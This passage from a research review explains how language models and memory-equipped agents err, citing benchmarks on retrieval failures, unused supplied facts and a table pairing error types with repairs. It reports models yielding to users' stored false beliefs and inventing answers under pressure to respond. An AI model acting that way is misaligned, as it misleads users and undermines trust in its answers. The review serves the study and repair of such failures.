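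*PRISM* also sorts questions rather than individual errors. Any wrong answer to a question meant to reveal false knowledge counts as a knowledge error, even if the model never stored anything about the subject. The benchmark can show an engineer where a model is weak, but the engineer would still need to diagnose a particular wrong answer separately.

### Why a supplied fact may go unused

When a model lacks knowledge, the natural fix is to supply it, but the external-knowledge methods left about 80% of confabulations uncorrected. The study doesn't establish why, but suggests that the added text may often have lacked the missing fact. Research on memory systems for agents shows other ways this fix can fail. These systems store notes from past conversations, search them when a new request arrives and put the results in the model's context.

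In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) trace errors to four points in this process. A system may lose an important detail when it summarises a conversation, fail to store the information, fail to find it later, or find it and give it to a model that doesn't use it properly. In one test, a text said that a character called Thorne built clockwork automatons only when his motivation was at least 8 out of 10. The system's notes kept the automatons and a motivation chart but lost the threshold. Without it, the model couldn't give a definite no when asked whether Thorne would start one at 5 out of 10. It answered "Probably not", but added that he might tinker.

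Obvious improvements often helped little. Using a stronger model in the memory system usually didn't raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it, partly because the stronger model wrote longer notes. Retrieving more notes helped mainly when the system had failed to find the right ones. Storing conversations word for word kept details that summaries lose, but made scattered facts harder to find. To choose a fix, a developer therefore has to know which step failed, just as with errors about facts stored in the model's weights.

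In Garg and colleagues' tests, models rarely misused the right notes once they had them. Yuan, Su and Yao found something similar in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), where GPT-5-mini answered 1,540 questions about long conversations. They compared nine combinations of storage and search methods for the notes. Across these combinations, the search failed to supply enough information for 11% to 46% of questions, while the model answered 4% to 8% wrongly despite having at least one relevant note.

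Unused facts become a larger part of the problem as the search improves. With raw conversation text and a simple keyword search, they accounted for about one in eight of the errors. With the best search, they accounted for a third, because most of the other errors had gone. (Some of them may still be search failures, since one relevant note isn't always enough to answer a question.)

Models do worse when nobody tells them which fact to look for. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on requests such as "book that flight", where they have to fill in the details from earlier conversations. The score combines the share of required details the agent supplies with the share of its supplied details that are correct. With ordinary search, the best score was about 31 out of 100. When the researchers gave the model the right memories, the score rose only to about 54, so better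 search would help a lot but leave much of the difficulty.

The amount and form of the text probably matter too. When Hu and colleagues put two short profiles in the prompt, the models almost stopped confusing one scientist with another. Their questions also specified exactly which facts to compare, whereas a model given the request "book that flight" has to work out which facts matter.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a way to find which step failed. The agent first writes and searches its own notes. The researchers then replace its search with a perfect one, and finally replace its notes too, so the model is certain to have the evidence. They include competing information without marking which is correct, so the model still has to choose.

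Suppose, hypothetically, that the agent answers 50% of questions correctly on its own, 70% with perfect search and 85% with both perfect search and perfect notes. Search errors then account for 20 points of the lost accuracy, note-taking errors for 15 and the model's use of the evidence for the remaining 15. Researchers could run a similar check on the confabulations that external knowledge failed to correct. If the model still answered wrongly with the right fact in its context, better search would not help.

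Supplying more information can also do harm. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added memories of a user's mistaken beliefs before factual questions. In one example, the user had learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. With such memories added, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56% to 40%. This is close to yielding to a user's false correction, except that the user may have stated the belief weeks earlier and doesn't repeat it in the new question.

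Even accurate memories can mislead an agent. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tested memory systems on 76 programming tasks that agents had solved in all three attempts without memory. Among the failures that followed, the researchers found 115 in which a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. Agents tended to treat an old solution as the answer instead of checking it against the current task, and some kept to it despite evidence that it didn't work. In Reason's terms, this is a rule-based mistake. The count doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows that adding memory can make agents fail tasks they had solved without it.

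### Matching errors to repairs

The table below combines these results with the other experiments on language models. "Human error science" marks categories that psychologists or accident researchers had already described, even where machine learning researchers devised the diagnostic and the repair. Most of the trials tested a repair on only one or two kinds of error, so the table shows that a repair can help, but not that it works better than every alternative. No trial supports the row on source errors.

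| Error | Cheapest diagnostic | Repair and evidence | Cost of the wrong repair | Origin of the category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval failure | Ask in about ten wordings, then with related text | An accuracy instruction corrected 9–51% of errors despite knowledge; thinking also helped | A needless search costs time and may add misleading text | Human error science |
| Missing knowledge | Same test; neither rewording nor related text brings out the fact | External knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations; permission to abstain brought out doubt in most | Asking again produces more wrong answers and a few lucky ones | Human error science |
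| Conflation | Ask about each person or thing separately | Supplying both profiles removed nearly all confusion between scientists; contrastive decoding helped small models | Choosing the most common of several answers keeps the error | Both: it resembles habit slips, but training experiments identified it in models |
| Fabrication under pressure to answer | Repeat the request with a way to decline | An escape option stopped GPT-5.5's inventions but did little for most open models | More pressure for a complete answer produces more inventions | Human error science |
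| Yielding to a false claim | Ask again in a new conversation | Presenting the claim as an unverified quotation cut repetitions from 70 to 13 in 167 cases | Erasing the conversation also removes users' correct corrections | Human error science |
| Source error | Check the log to see who or what wrote the text | Have a program label the source; untested | A better search may return the same mislabelled text | Human error science |
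| Supplied fact not used | Put the fact in the context and ask again | Contrastive decoding raised Llama-2-7B's use of facts that conflicted with its training from 8.5% to 26.8% | More memories can mislead; *MemDev-Bench* found 115 such failures | Machine learning alone |
| Reasoning error | Supply every fact needed and check the working | Reasoning training cut one model's mathematics errors by 5.9 points | The same training raised its knowledge errors by about 24 points, as Wu and colleagues found | Machine learning alone, as a category in *PRISM* |
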